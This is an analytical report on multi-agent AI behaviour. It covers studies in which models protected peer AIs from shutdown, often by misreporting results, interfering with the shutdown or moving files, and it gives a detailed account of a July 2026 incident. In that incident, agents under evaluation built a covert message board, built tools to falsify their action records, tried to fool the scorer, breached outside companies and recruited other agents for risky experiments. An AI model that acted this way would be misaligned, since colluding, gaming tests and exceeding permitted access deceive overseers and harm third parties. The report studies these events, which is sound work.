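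The instruction was also ambiguous. A person sent to fetch something would normally assume that the sender didn't want them to die for it, so agents that turned back could have been trying to do what the researchers intended. A clearer experiment would let agents reach the treasure before the poison killed them, and tell them that the treasure mattered more than their survival.

### Protecting another AI from shutdown

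An agent can also try to keep other agents running. Potter and colleagues at the University of California called this peer preservation in a 2026 study of eight models. According to *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication of part of the study, a model has to assess another AI's work or manage the server that stores that AI. Doing the job honestly will lead to the other AI's shutdown or deletion.

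The researchers varied how well the two had worked together. A company file or a stored memory rated trust in the partnership at 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. They counted how often the model misreported the peer's results, interfered with the shutdown, behaved differently when the setting appeared unmonitored, or moved the peer's files without permission.

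*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) reports that all eight models acted to protect a peer. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often. According to Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения*, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of an AI that wasn't its partner about 15% of the time, and with the shutdown of an ally almost every time. Some Claude models instead openly refused the task, calling the shutdown unethical.

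The replication tested five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. In most scenarios, models again protected good peers more often than bad ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model. With 50 runs, an observed rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. A good relationship therefore seems to make models more likely to protect a peer, but the size of the effect is uncertain, especially for Gemini 3 Flash, which had the most striking figures.

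### Loyalty, usefulness or a cue in the prompt

The argument for instrumental convergence implies that an agent has reason to protect a colleague that will help it later. A peer with a trust score of 9.5 would probably be more helpful than one with a score of 2.1, so this could explain the effect of a good relationship, but so could loyalty. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling the model that it will never work with a good peer again. A model that only wanted future help should then stop protecting that peer.

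Other results are harder to explain by usefulness. In the replication, the smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected their peers more than the larger ones did, although larger models should be better at working out what will help them later. Rambler adds that Gemini 3 Pro often interfered with its own shutdown when another AI was present but hardly ever when alone, even though an agent that needs to survive to finish its work needs to do so in both cases.

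Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt didn't mention preserving the peer. This rules out a direct instruction, but the trust score could still have acted as a hint. It has little to do with grading someone's work, so a model might infer that it was supposed to take the relationship into account. Toback's *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That* (2026) describes a scenario at a fictional company called OpenBrain, which is also the name of the AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers. A model that recognised the name might have continued a story about disloyal AI.

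Simple misunderstanding explains less of the rule-breaking. The replicators used another model to classify the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 wrote before acting. In 99% of the cases where it broke the rules, its reasoning included both an acknowledgment that it was going against its instructions and a justification for doing so.

Potter and colleagues thought the models might be imitating how people protect those they care about. In Fortune (2026), they also suggested a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The replication tested the solidarity idea by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rates for human employees and AI peers were not significantly different, so there is no need to assume a special loyalty among AI systems to explain these results. The text that models learn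 from includes many examples of similar behavior by people, such as managers inflating a friend's performance review.

Training could be another source of the behaviour. The replicators tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from several stages of training. At three successive stages, the rates for the four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%. The later stages changed the mix of misconduct but did little to reduce the total. The replicators couldn't test the version that came before training on examples of how an assistant should respond, because it couldn't use the necessary tools. They therefore couldn't determine whether the tendency came from imitating human text or from learning to be helpful.

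### Help that depends on a label

Cassel and colleagues tested whether models help one another when no agent is about to be shut down. They ran five models in seven settings and counted behaviour such as comforting another agent or giving up resources for it. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved this way 38% of the time on average, and the other models 27–32%.

In one setting, a model's jobs fill a shared computing queue, and a newly arrived agent can't work unless the model gives up some of its places. All five models sometimes gave up places, even though this left fewer for their own assigned tasks, so the result is poor evidence that models hoard resources for their goals. Their behavior could easily be trained helpfulness extended to a new kind of recipient, as Cassel and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest that models that help one another might be assuming a shared goal or following human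 norms.

In another setting, Claude chose whether to share purchased resources with another model. The researchers varied both the other model and the name Claude saw for it. Claude shared in 51% of sessions when GPT-5.5 was labeled Opus 4.8, but in only 15% when Opus 4.8 was labeled GPT-5.5. The name clearly affected how often Claude shared, but the model's actual identity had no significant effect.

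Claude seldom gave the other agent's name as a reason for its choice. It usually said that sharing with an agent labelled as Claude was efficient, and that it kept resources from an agent with another label because it was concentrating on its own task. This is a reason to be cautious about other transcripts too, including GPT-4o's remarks about needing energy and Kimi's justifications for protecting a peer, because an agent's explanation may be part of the story it is telling rather than an account of what caused its behaviour.

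Favouring a familiar name could also affect teams that choose their own members. Cassel and colleagues cite studies in which models that grade answers prefer answers written by the same model. If such models supplied the ratings in a system like DyLAN, they could gradually fill a team with agents like themselves without any of them trying to keep control of it.

Models treat one another better in some roles than in others. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) describes tests in which a manager model's subordinate refuses a task. Anthropic's models did not threaten the subordinate, but all the models from other developers did. In the experiments by Cassel and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a distressed agent 43% of the time as its manager but only 14% as its peer. A general wish to protect other AI systems would not explain the threats, and the difference in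 comforting suggests that models learn the duties of a role from how people behave in it.

Cassel and colleagues mostly paired each model with one other agent, and they expect larger groups to behave in ways that pairs do not.

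## How isolated OpenAI agents came to pursue shared projects in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents formed a group that nobody had set up. OpenAI was testing them on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and worked together to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

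The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

### One scorer for many tasks

The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that particular weakness to retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, and an automated scorer determines whether it has passed. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and some could work for several days.

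Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because no agent could reach the flag through the program's weakness, even though the weakness was real. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the programs have this problem. OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Both figures can be right only if models sometimes got the correct answer by a route the creators hadn't intended.

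The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 tasks.

An agent with an impossible task can pass only if the scorer accepts something other than a real solution. The agents had to break into different programs, but the same scorer graded them all. If each agent's final goal was to pass its own task, finding a general way to fool the scorer was an instrumental sub-goal they could share.

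Within an hour of the first message on the agents' main message board, one agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that it gave the right answer. But the agents had read the benchmark's research paper and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Much of the group's later work was an attempt to get past this check. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag it had worked out.

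Given what the agents believed, it made sense to share general methods. Suppose six agents are working on each of 200 impossible tasks. A discovery about one program helps five other agents, while a way past the scorer helps all 1,199 others. One agent passing also doesn't make it harder for another to pass. This is close to the case the crowd argument describes, because a way past the scorer is useful to everyone and easy to share.

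Some agents with identical tasks formed small teams. At least one agent considered keeping a method to itself for a while, because a rush of users might lead someone to block the method.

### Five days on the message board

The agents communicated through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that OpenAI had given them access to. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a note there asking for ideas. The table shows how the board developed after that.

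| Date | Agents on the board | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 July | 53 after three hours, 76 after six | Asking for help and looking for real solutions |
| 10 July | Many more, as OpenAI starts new batches | Looking for ways to fool the scorer |
| 11 July | More batches arrive and messages peak | Attacking Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many stop at once, at about 01:30 | Continuing the attack without its main coordinators |
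| 13 July | Fewer remain, and Hugging Face shuts them out | Gaining more control over Artifactory |

The first 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in three hours. Growth slowed over the next three hours, when 23 more agents joined and the group posted another 765 messages. The group became much larger after OpenAI started new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

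The crowd argument predicts that a growing group will move from solving particular tasks to fooling the scorer, as these agents did. But many agents were also concluding that their own tasks were impossible, which would have led even a lone agent to focus on the scorer, and one agent had begun assigning many of the others to work on fooling it.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to get private data from the company's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board were then taking part in the attack, and the share soon passed 90%. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files were about Hugging Face.

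METR counts 533 agents active on the board in this period and finds that over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. The roughly 700 attackers were about 58% of all the agents that used the board that week, but some of those agents weren't running during the attack.

These agents were also an unusual sample. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board, and those that did had usually found it while looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when it let them reason for longer. The 90% figure therefore describes agents that had already shown persistence and a willingness to break the rules. Nobody planned this selection, which happened because the board was hard to find.

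At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running. By early that day, the group had lost all eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July.

### Messages, access, tools and information

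The group's projects served four sub-goals that would help with almost any ExploitGym task. One was better communication. Within a day, the board's main list had grown too long to read easily. On 9 July, an agent created a separate mailbox for replies to its messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent did the same, apparently without knowing about the first, and this time other agents copied the idea. The agents also developed ways to send large files in pieces, and had shared more than 5,000 files by 13 July.

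Another sub-goal was access to computers and networks. The agents first reached the internet through Artifactory. They then broke into a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. This gave them more convenient access, and they used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. By 13 July, they also had administrator access to Artifactory. METR doesn't know whether or how they used it. Acquiring access before having a definite use for it is much like the classic sub-goal of acquiring resources.

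The agents also built shared tools. They made versions of many test programs that an agent could solve in the intended way, but METR never saw them get the test system to use one. They developed other tools for falsifying the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts METR studied, about 7%, contained small tests of these tools. The agents found no way to remove what was already in the record.

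One set of tools dealt with resets. An agent's computing environment sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, erasing the agent's recent memory. Agents seem to have begun saving copies of their notes on the board so that their work would survive. This resembles the survival sub-goal, although the agents were protecting their progress on the task rather than themselves.

Agents also tried to predict the resets, with little success. One expected many resets at a particular time and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but this did not happen. Another eventually built an automatic log, which seems to have revealed one minor detail of how the resets worked.

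The remaining sub-goal was to learn about the scorer. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the scorer handles it. With a message board, the agent could arrange for information to reach other agents after it had stopped. One such experiment revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

METR says the attack on Hugging Face had largely the same purpose, while OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

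| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

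Most of the agents were interested in both the scorer and solutions, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The model classified about 60% of the agents as most interested in the scorer and about 30% as most interested in solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and it notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

### What the group achieved

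METR thinks that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of these milestones alone. The clearest example is learning what happens after submission, because an agent stops running when it submits and so can't use what its own submission reveals. The other cases are less certain. METR would need further experiments to find out how hard the milestones were, and it couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

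In the period METR studied, the group did not achieve its main aim of finding a general way to get past the scorer. The board may have made some agents less likely to pass. Members told newcomers that the scorer would reject the flags they had worked out, and sometimes warned them not to look at these flags. An isolated agent that found the same method might have submitted its flag and passed. Some members may have done this too, but METR did not closely examine what agents submitted at the end.

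Gallow's example of becoming a billionaire showed that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. The OpenAI agents pursued something they didn't need because they were wrong about the scorer. Whether an agent pursues a sub-goal depends on whether it believes the sub-goal is useful, and communication can spread false beliefs as easily as true ones.

### How much the investigators could see

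The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is disclosed in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

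People could not read that much material in the time available, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR warns that the model may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and can't rule out that it lied.

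The figures for participation and messages are better supported than the accounts of motives. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them. But almost all the transcripts came from agents that had found the board, so they can't show how many other agents would have ignored it or what those agents did instead.

Nearly all the transcripts also come from one week, 7 to 13 July, and agents went on to compromise some of OpenAI's own systems by 19 July. On that day, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Agents could therefore benefit from the group's work after most of its members had stopped. METR can't rule out that the agents achieved their main aim after 13 July.

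### Why did they work together?

The crowd argument explains the group by what its members needed, which fits the large share of unsolved tasks on the board and the general usefulness of the joint projects. The agents also started more than one board. Another was already active on Artifactory about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, describes two more boards on Artifactory and at least two places on the open internet where the agents communicated.

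The number of boards suggests that the group didn't depend on one agent's lucky idea. But about 95% of the attackers ran on the same internal research model, in the same surroundings, so the boards aren't independent evidence that agents in general would do this.

The agents may have found it easier to cooperate because they were copies. METR noticed that they often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because they had so much in common. Each agent could still have free-ridden by using what others posted while working only on its own task. METR noticed no such free-riding, and found only a few explicit trades, such as one agent offering to watch over another's modified program if the other did the same. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would gain information for others.

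The choice of model seems to have mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in METR's main set, or about 10%, but only about 5% of the attackers. On these rough figures, about 30% of the Sol agents that came across the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% of those running on the research model. The gap could also reflect when the two sets of agents ran.

Training better explains the free help. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and trained the research model to be persistent and collaborate. OpenAI reports that agents occasionally used improvised channels during training too, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. On 12 May, for example, an agent in a training run left a note on Artifactory asking for a missing file, and other agents began finding such notes the next day. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes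 for months* (Forlini, 2026) describes a conference talk in which OpenAI staff traced the breach back to 7 May.

OpenAI replaced its copy of Artifactory on 6 July, which erased the existing messages, but agents had started a new board by 8 July. The research model had been trained while an earlier board existed, so deleting the messages would not have removed anything it had learned from using them.

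The group also had time to develop because nobody stopped it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff decided the evaluation could continue.

Agents may also have taken messages from other agents as instructions, or followed the majority, as people often do. METR quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but decided to continue, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

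These explanations are compatible. The common scorer explains what the agents worked on, while training to collaborate helps explain why they turned to one another and helped so freely. Without that training, they might have looked for the same information separately.

A later test by OpenAI suggests that a shared need was not enough to produce shared projects. Agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its public products, even though they still had the same kind of tasks to pass. However, the test measured break-ins, not cooperation, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

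METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, so the explanation probably isn't specific to one OpenAI model. Other companies may train their agents to collaborate too, though.

Researchers could test whether agents share discoveries out of need or out of habit by giving them impossible tasks and a shared channel. Telling the agents that only the first ten to pass will count would give each one a reason to keep its discoveries to itself. If agents with collaborative training kept sharing while others stopped, training would be the better explanation.

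## How the July 2026 agent group recruited, directed and replaced members

If groups shape their membership and incentives to serve their goals, the agents on OpenAI's message board should have tried to shape both, but they had few ways to do so. Any agent that found the board could write on it, and METR saw no agent succeed in deleting a message. METR also describes no case of the group paying, fining or expelling a member.

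The agents passed on work, gave one another orders and found volunteers for risky jobs. This could mean the group had an aim of its own, but the members may also have been calculating what was best for themselves, or cooperating because OpenAI had trained them to.

### A successor with a larger budget

Each agent had a budget that limited how long it could run. On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. It asked for the founder's notes, offering credit and collaboration in return. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over its research, and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer thanked the founder and skipped a source code inspection that the founder had already done.

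The handover was less formal than Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests by calling the newcomer the "new boss". The founder had no formal position to pass on, and it kept working, testing a new way to falsify its own records later that day. At about the time of the handover, the founder had the idea of looking for Hugging Face credentials. Other agents took up that search, which led to the attack, while the successor mostly worked on other projects.

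The handover resembles the LessWrong Wiki's example of two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker leaves the work to the stronger. That explanation fits if the founder wanted its task solved and didn't care which agent solved it. But sharing notes also made sense if the founder wanted to be the one to pass the test, because sharing took very little effort and the successor might find something useful before the founder's budget ran out.

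Some agents passed on what they knew as their own runs were ending. They could expect nothing in return, so concern for other agents or a trained habit of collaborating explains this better than self-interest does.

### Orders that nobody had to follow

The successor decided to delegate most of the work. METR estimates that it sent about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and about 10% over the periods when it was active. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The successor therefore had wide influence but probably reached fewer than half of the agents.

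Some agents gained influence through their discoveries, without a vote or appointment. For example, the first agent to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers became one of the main coordinators of the attack. After the leading coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, another agent took on an important coordinating role the next day. The group could therefore replace a coordinator without a procedure for choosing one, although its activity had fallen sharply by then.

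Even a selfish agent could have good reason to follow an assignment. Suppose 20 agents want to investigate 20 possible weaknesses in the scorer and will share whatever they find. If each picks one at random, they will cover about 13 on average, because some will pick the same one. If a coordinator assigns each agent a different weakness, they will cover all 20. An agent with no reason to prefer one weakness over another loses nothing by following its assignment.

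The successor made a similar point about duplicated effort in its own reasoning. Obedience of this kind is weak evidence that members put the group first. A better test is whether an agent obeys orders that could prevent its own success.

### Finding agents with little to lose

METR calls it a "self-risking experiment" when an agent risks failing its own task to gain information for other agents. Many of these experiments used trip-wires. Before submitting its answer, an agent would leave behind a script that posted a message when something read the file containing its flag. Only other agents could benefit from the script, and a malfunction could interrupt the scoring and make the agent fail.

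Agent 49903 proposed the idea on 9 July, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. Some accidentally set off their own trip-wires and apologised for the false alarm. A few succeeded, but their messages usually showed only that some process had read the flag.

Interest then faded until the founder's successor put a series of agents in charge of the project and told them to recruit others whose budgets were running out. The agents recruited on 10 July seem to have learned nothing. Early the next day, another recruit built the trip-wire that revealed part of the scorer's command, with help from about half a dozen agents.

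Other experiments were more dangerous. Some agents tried to take down the program they were supposed to break into, hoping that the test system would replace it with an easier version. If it didn't, they would almost certainly fail their task. One volunteer received permission on condition that it accept "permadeath". Another tried to make its computing environment reset, and its transcript ends immediately afterwards. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

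Recruiters mainly argued that volunteers had little to lose. Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen the flag they had worked out, because they expected the scorer to find this in their records and fail them. A recruiter could tell a poisoned agent that it had nothing to lose by volunteering for an experiment, which might help hundreds of others.

To see why this argument works, take a hypothetical experiment that ends the volunteer's chance of passing but raises the chance of each of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points. Together, those 300 agents would gain an expected 0.3 passes.

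| Volunteer's chance of passing without the experiment | How much it must value another agent's pass, compared with its own |
|---|---|
| 0% | Any amount above zero |
| 3% | More than 10% |
| 15% | More than 50% |
| 30% | More than 100% |

An entirely selfish agent has no reason to volunteer, even in the first row, because it gains nothing. But an agent that cares slightly about others should volunteer if its own chance is low enough. The recruiters could therefore get volunteers by looking for agents with small budgets or poisoned records, without making any agent more altruistic or offering a reward.

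The group didn't always choose agents that were nearly finished. One recruit had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its chance, but other agents urged it to go ahead. It eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR could not determine how that experiment went.

Another recruit, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter reminded it that it was poisoned and asked it to keep its promise. In its reasoning, KAM1196A weighed its reluctance to waste its remaining budget against fairness and the value of the result to others, and decided to go ahead. METR is not certain that it ran the experiment. KAM1196A also developed one of the group's most advanced methods for falsifying records, so the recruiter may have been asking an especially capable member to risk its run.

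The claim that poisoned agents had nothing to lose was probably false. As far as METR knows, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent got its flag, so a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting its flag. The recruiter's message seems to have asked KAM1196A to submit a deliberately wrong flag instead. If so, the recruit was giving up a nearly certain pass. The recruiters also mistakenly believed that the scorer checked how agents got their flags, so they may not have been lying.

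The recruiters looked for the agents that would lose least, but a false belief made them badly underestimate the loss. This makes it hard to explain the experiments as a sensible use of the group's members.

### Recruitment without exclusion

The group also tried to protect some of its members. When one agent announced a way to falsify the output of its commands, another agent, not yet poisoned, asked whether it could use this to fake a legitimate capture of the flag. The inventor replied that the method could do this, but warned the other agent not to try yet because a failed attempt might poison that agent, and suggested testing the method on harmless text first.

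The warning doesn't show that the inventor was putting the group first. A planner trying to get the most from the whole group would also keep unpoisoned agents safe and use poisoned ones for risky tests, but the warning was good advice for the agent that received it too.

Recruiters chose agents for particular jobs, mainly considering their budgets and whether they were poisoned. METR describes no attempt to check whether newcomers shared the group's aims before they used the board. It also reports no penalty for agents that never volunteered, whereas communes can keep out people who won't contribute by demanding sacrifices from members. Membership depended on which agents OpenAI launched and which of them happened to find the board.

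The group had less need to screen newcomers than most human groups do. Nearly all the agents were trying to get past the same scorer, and most were copies of one model. Newcomers couldn't vote to change the group's goal, and they could use a shared method without leaving less of it for others. The fact that this group didn't screen newcomers therefore doesn't show that a group with more to fear from them would also admit everyone.

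### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agents needed rules for shared files and equipment because one agent could ruin another's work by changing something at the wrong time. A file or project could have an owner responsible for it. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to let them proceed, STOP to halt an action, or VETO to block a proposal. METR classifies about 3,800 messages as coordination, or 6% of the messages that weren't files, though this category also includes plans and assignments.

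In one case, the rules helped a small team replace an absent member. One agent was responsible for a modified test program that the team had stored, and only that agent was allowed to upload it. When the program disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate with a spare copy had to decide whether to break this rule. Recalling that another agent had once made an emergency upload after waiting for a while, the teammate announced a countdown, received no veto, and uploaded its copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and agreed not to make further changes.

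This is some of the best evidence that agents followed a procedure instead of each doing what it thought best. The teammate considered a rule, a precedent and the possibility of a veto, and the owner accepted the result. This small team comes closer to being a group agent than the whole board does, on the account of group agency based on a distinct decision procedure. But the procedure covered only one file, and each member also benefited from keeping the program available.

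The rules often failed when an agent was in a hurry or ignored them. One agent proposed a fairly risky action and said it would proceed unless someone vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite a HOLD, suspected the culprit was reckless or malicious, and planned to restore the files and post a VETO. A third noticed that many agents were violating a HOLD but decided to keep following it.

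Many agents followed these rules even though there was no penalty for breaking them. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an unenforced written rule did little to stop two firms from colluding. A likely reason is that the firms could earn more by breaking the rule, while agents on the board usually had little to gain by interfering with one another's work.

The rules mostly protected the agents' projects from other agents. One agent with access to credentials for a cloud service noted that no HOLD on the board covered them and concluded that it was free to see what they unlocked, although the board had no authority to permit this.

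### Who is giving the order?

Any agent could post under any name, and a false GO could cause an agent to do something irreversible. At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as someone else and triggered an unwanted response. Another worried that a malicious agent might impersonate others deliberately.

Some agents began using digital signatures. An agent creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it posts under its name. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the same agent and that nobody has altered it. But the agents had no independent way to confirm that the first agent to post a key under a name was entitled to that name.

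The first key that METR lists appeared at 07:33, and 18 other agents had posted keys by 09:51. These 19 agents sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. An important coordinator sent 90 of them. METR believes the coordinator adopted signing largely so that agents could prove who had issued a HOLD, GO or VETO.

Signing messages protected the agents only if they checked the signatures. One agent considered whether to verify a message, ran the attached script without checking its signature, and reported that it had acted on signed authority.

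METR describes agents using signatures to establish whose instructions to trust, but not to decide who could take part. The group could also have used signatures to ignore anyone it didn't recognise, which would have been a step towards controlling membership.

After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board, learned the practice from the earlier messages and sent many more signed messages. METR did not investigate this later activity because it fell outside the agreed dates. The practice outlasted many of the agents that had started it. Nobody needed to plan for this, because the old messages were still there and the later agents had the same reason to want to know who was writing.

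### Agents that refused

Shortly before submitting its answer, 49903, the agent that proposed trip-wires, set up a more ambitious version of its own that might also have given it another way to pass. It estimated that this version would help in less than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of ruining its task, and it deleted the trip-wire minutes before submitting.

This looks like an individual calculation, which also fits the recruiters' success elsewhere. Agent 49903 thought it still had a chance of passing worth protecting, while the recruit with the very large budget came to think its own chance was close to zero. METR gives examples of agents accepting and refusing, but not how often each happened. Researchers would need acceptance and refusal rates, grouped by how likely the agents thought they were to pass, to see how far this calculation explains their choices.

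Other agents refused for ethical reasons. One decided not to join the attack on Hugging Face because it recognised another agent's uploads as malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart the company's machines.

A veto also prevented one form of deception. An agent that had found access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to request a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information. The first agent complied. The agent that vetoed the idea had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and opened the way to the company's private data.

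None of the agents that METR studied reported the activity to a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. Gizmodo compares the agents to people in a mob, who excuse their actions because everyone else is doing the same. The comparison fits some of the agents' reasoning, but the veto shows that agents could still object to a proposal and persuade another agent to drop it.

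### Society, swarm or many copies?

People who studied the same evidence have described it very differently. Axios says the agents "built an organization". Mother Jones quotes David Rein, a METR employee who didn't work on the investigation, as calling them a "complex mini-society". It also quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, who was struck by their "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes of "peer altruism" and says agents pressured one another in a very human way.

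The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for writing of agent "civilizations", a word that appears in neither OpenAI's report nor METR's, and for describing the end of an agent's run as a form of death. Some of the other dramatic words, including "sacrifice", "collective" and "permadeath", come from the agents' own messages and reasoning. A model can pick up such words from human writing, so they may not accurately describe what it is doing.

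In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Newport warns against treating the agents' written reasoning as a record of why they acted. He cites research showing that models sometimes produce plausible explanations unrelated to how they reached an answer, and that they may imitate science fiction when a prompt mentions AI. The writer Venkatesh Rao similarly argues that an agent's text does not directly show the computation behind it, and that stories about the incident can go beyond the evidence.

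These warnings are a good reason to doubt claims about altruism that rest on quotations, but less reason to doubt claims about what the agents did. If an agent carried out a test that ended its run, it took that risk even if its remarks about sacrifice don't explain why.

Newport also objected to the word "swarm". He first explained the swarm as a way of managing prompts, in which one program divides a job and starts other programs to do the parts. On 1 September he added a correction saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent programs. The correction matters because programs started by another program normally work on its task, but these agents had their own tasks and OpenAI had not told them to work together.

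Readers of his article disagreed about whether the cooperation was "emergent". One called it emergent because hundreds of agents with different tasks had organised themselves without a manager. Another replied that cooperation was hardly surprising from a model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate. Both can be right, because agents trained to cooperate can still start recruiting others and signing orders without being asked to.

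Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* emphasises that nearly all the agents came from one internal model. Copies of a model can appear to make a collective decision when each is just reacting in the same way. If every copy has a 90% chance of joining an attack when it reads about a breakthrough, about 90% will join, even if the group has no way of making decisions. The rapid move to attacking Hugging Face looks much like this, because hundreds of agents read about a discovery and changed what they were doing without a vote or an order to all of them.

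Another reader defended describing agents as having goals and beliefs because this leads to testable predictions. For example, if the agents hadn't believed that the scorer would check their records, they probably wouldn't have put so much effort into falsifying them. That is a good argument for treating each agent as having goals. To justify treating the whole board as one agent, we would need a prediction that we couldn't make equally well from the members' own goals, beliefs and training. The team that replaced its absent owner comes closest to meeting this standard, since its rules help explain why the teammate waited for a veto.

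"Coalition" is a better word for most of what happened, because the agents had separate tasks and usually helped with projects that benefited all of them. But it doesn't fit the volunteers, who ran experiments they didn't expect to gain anything from.
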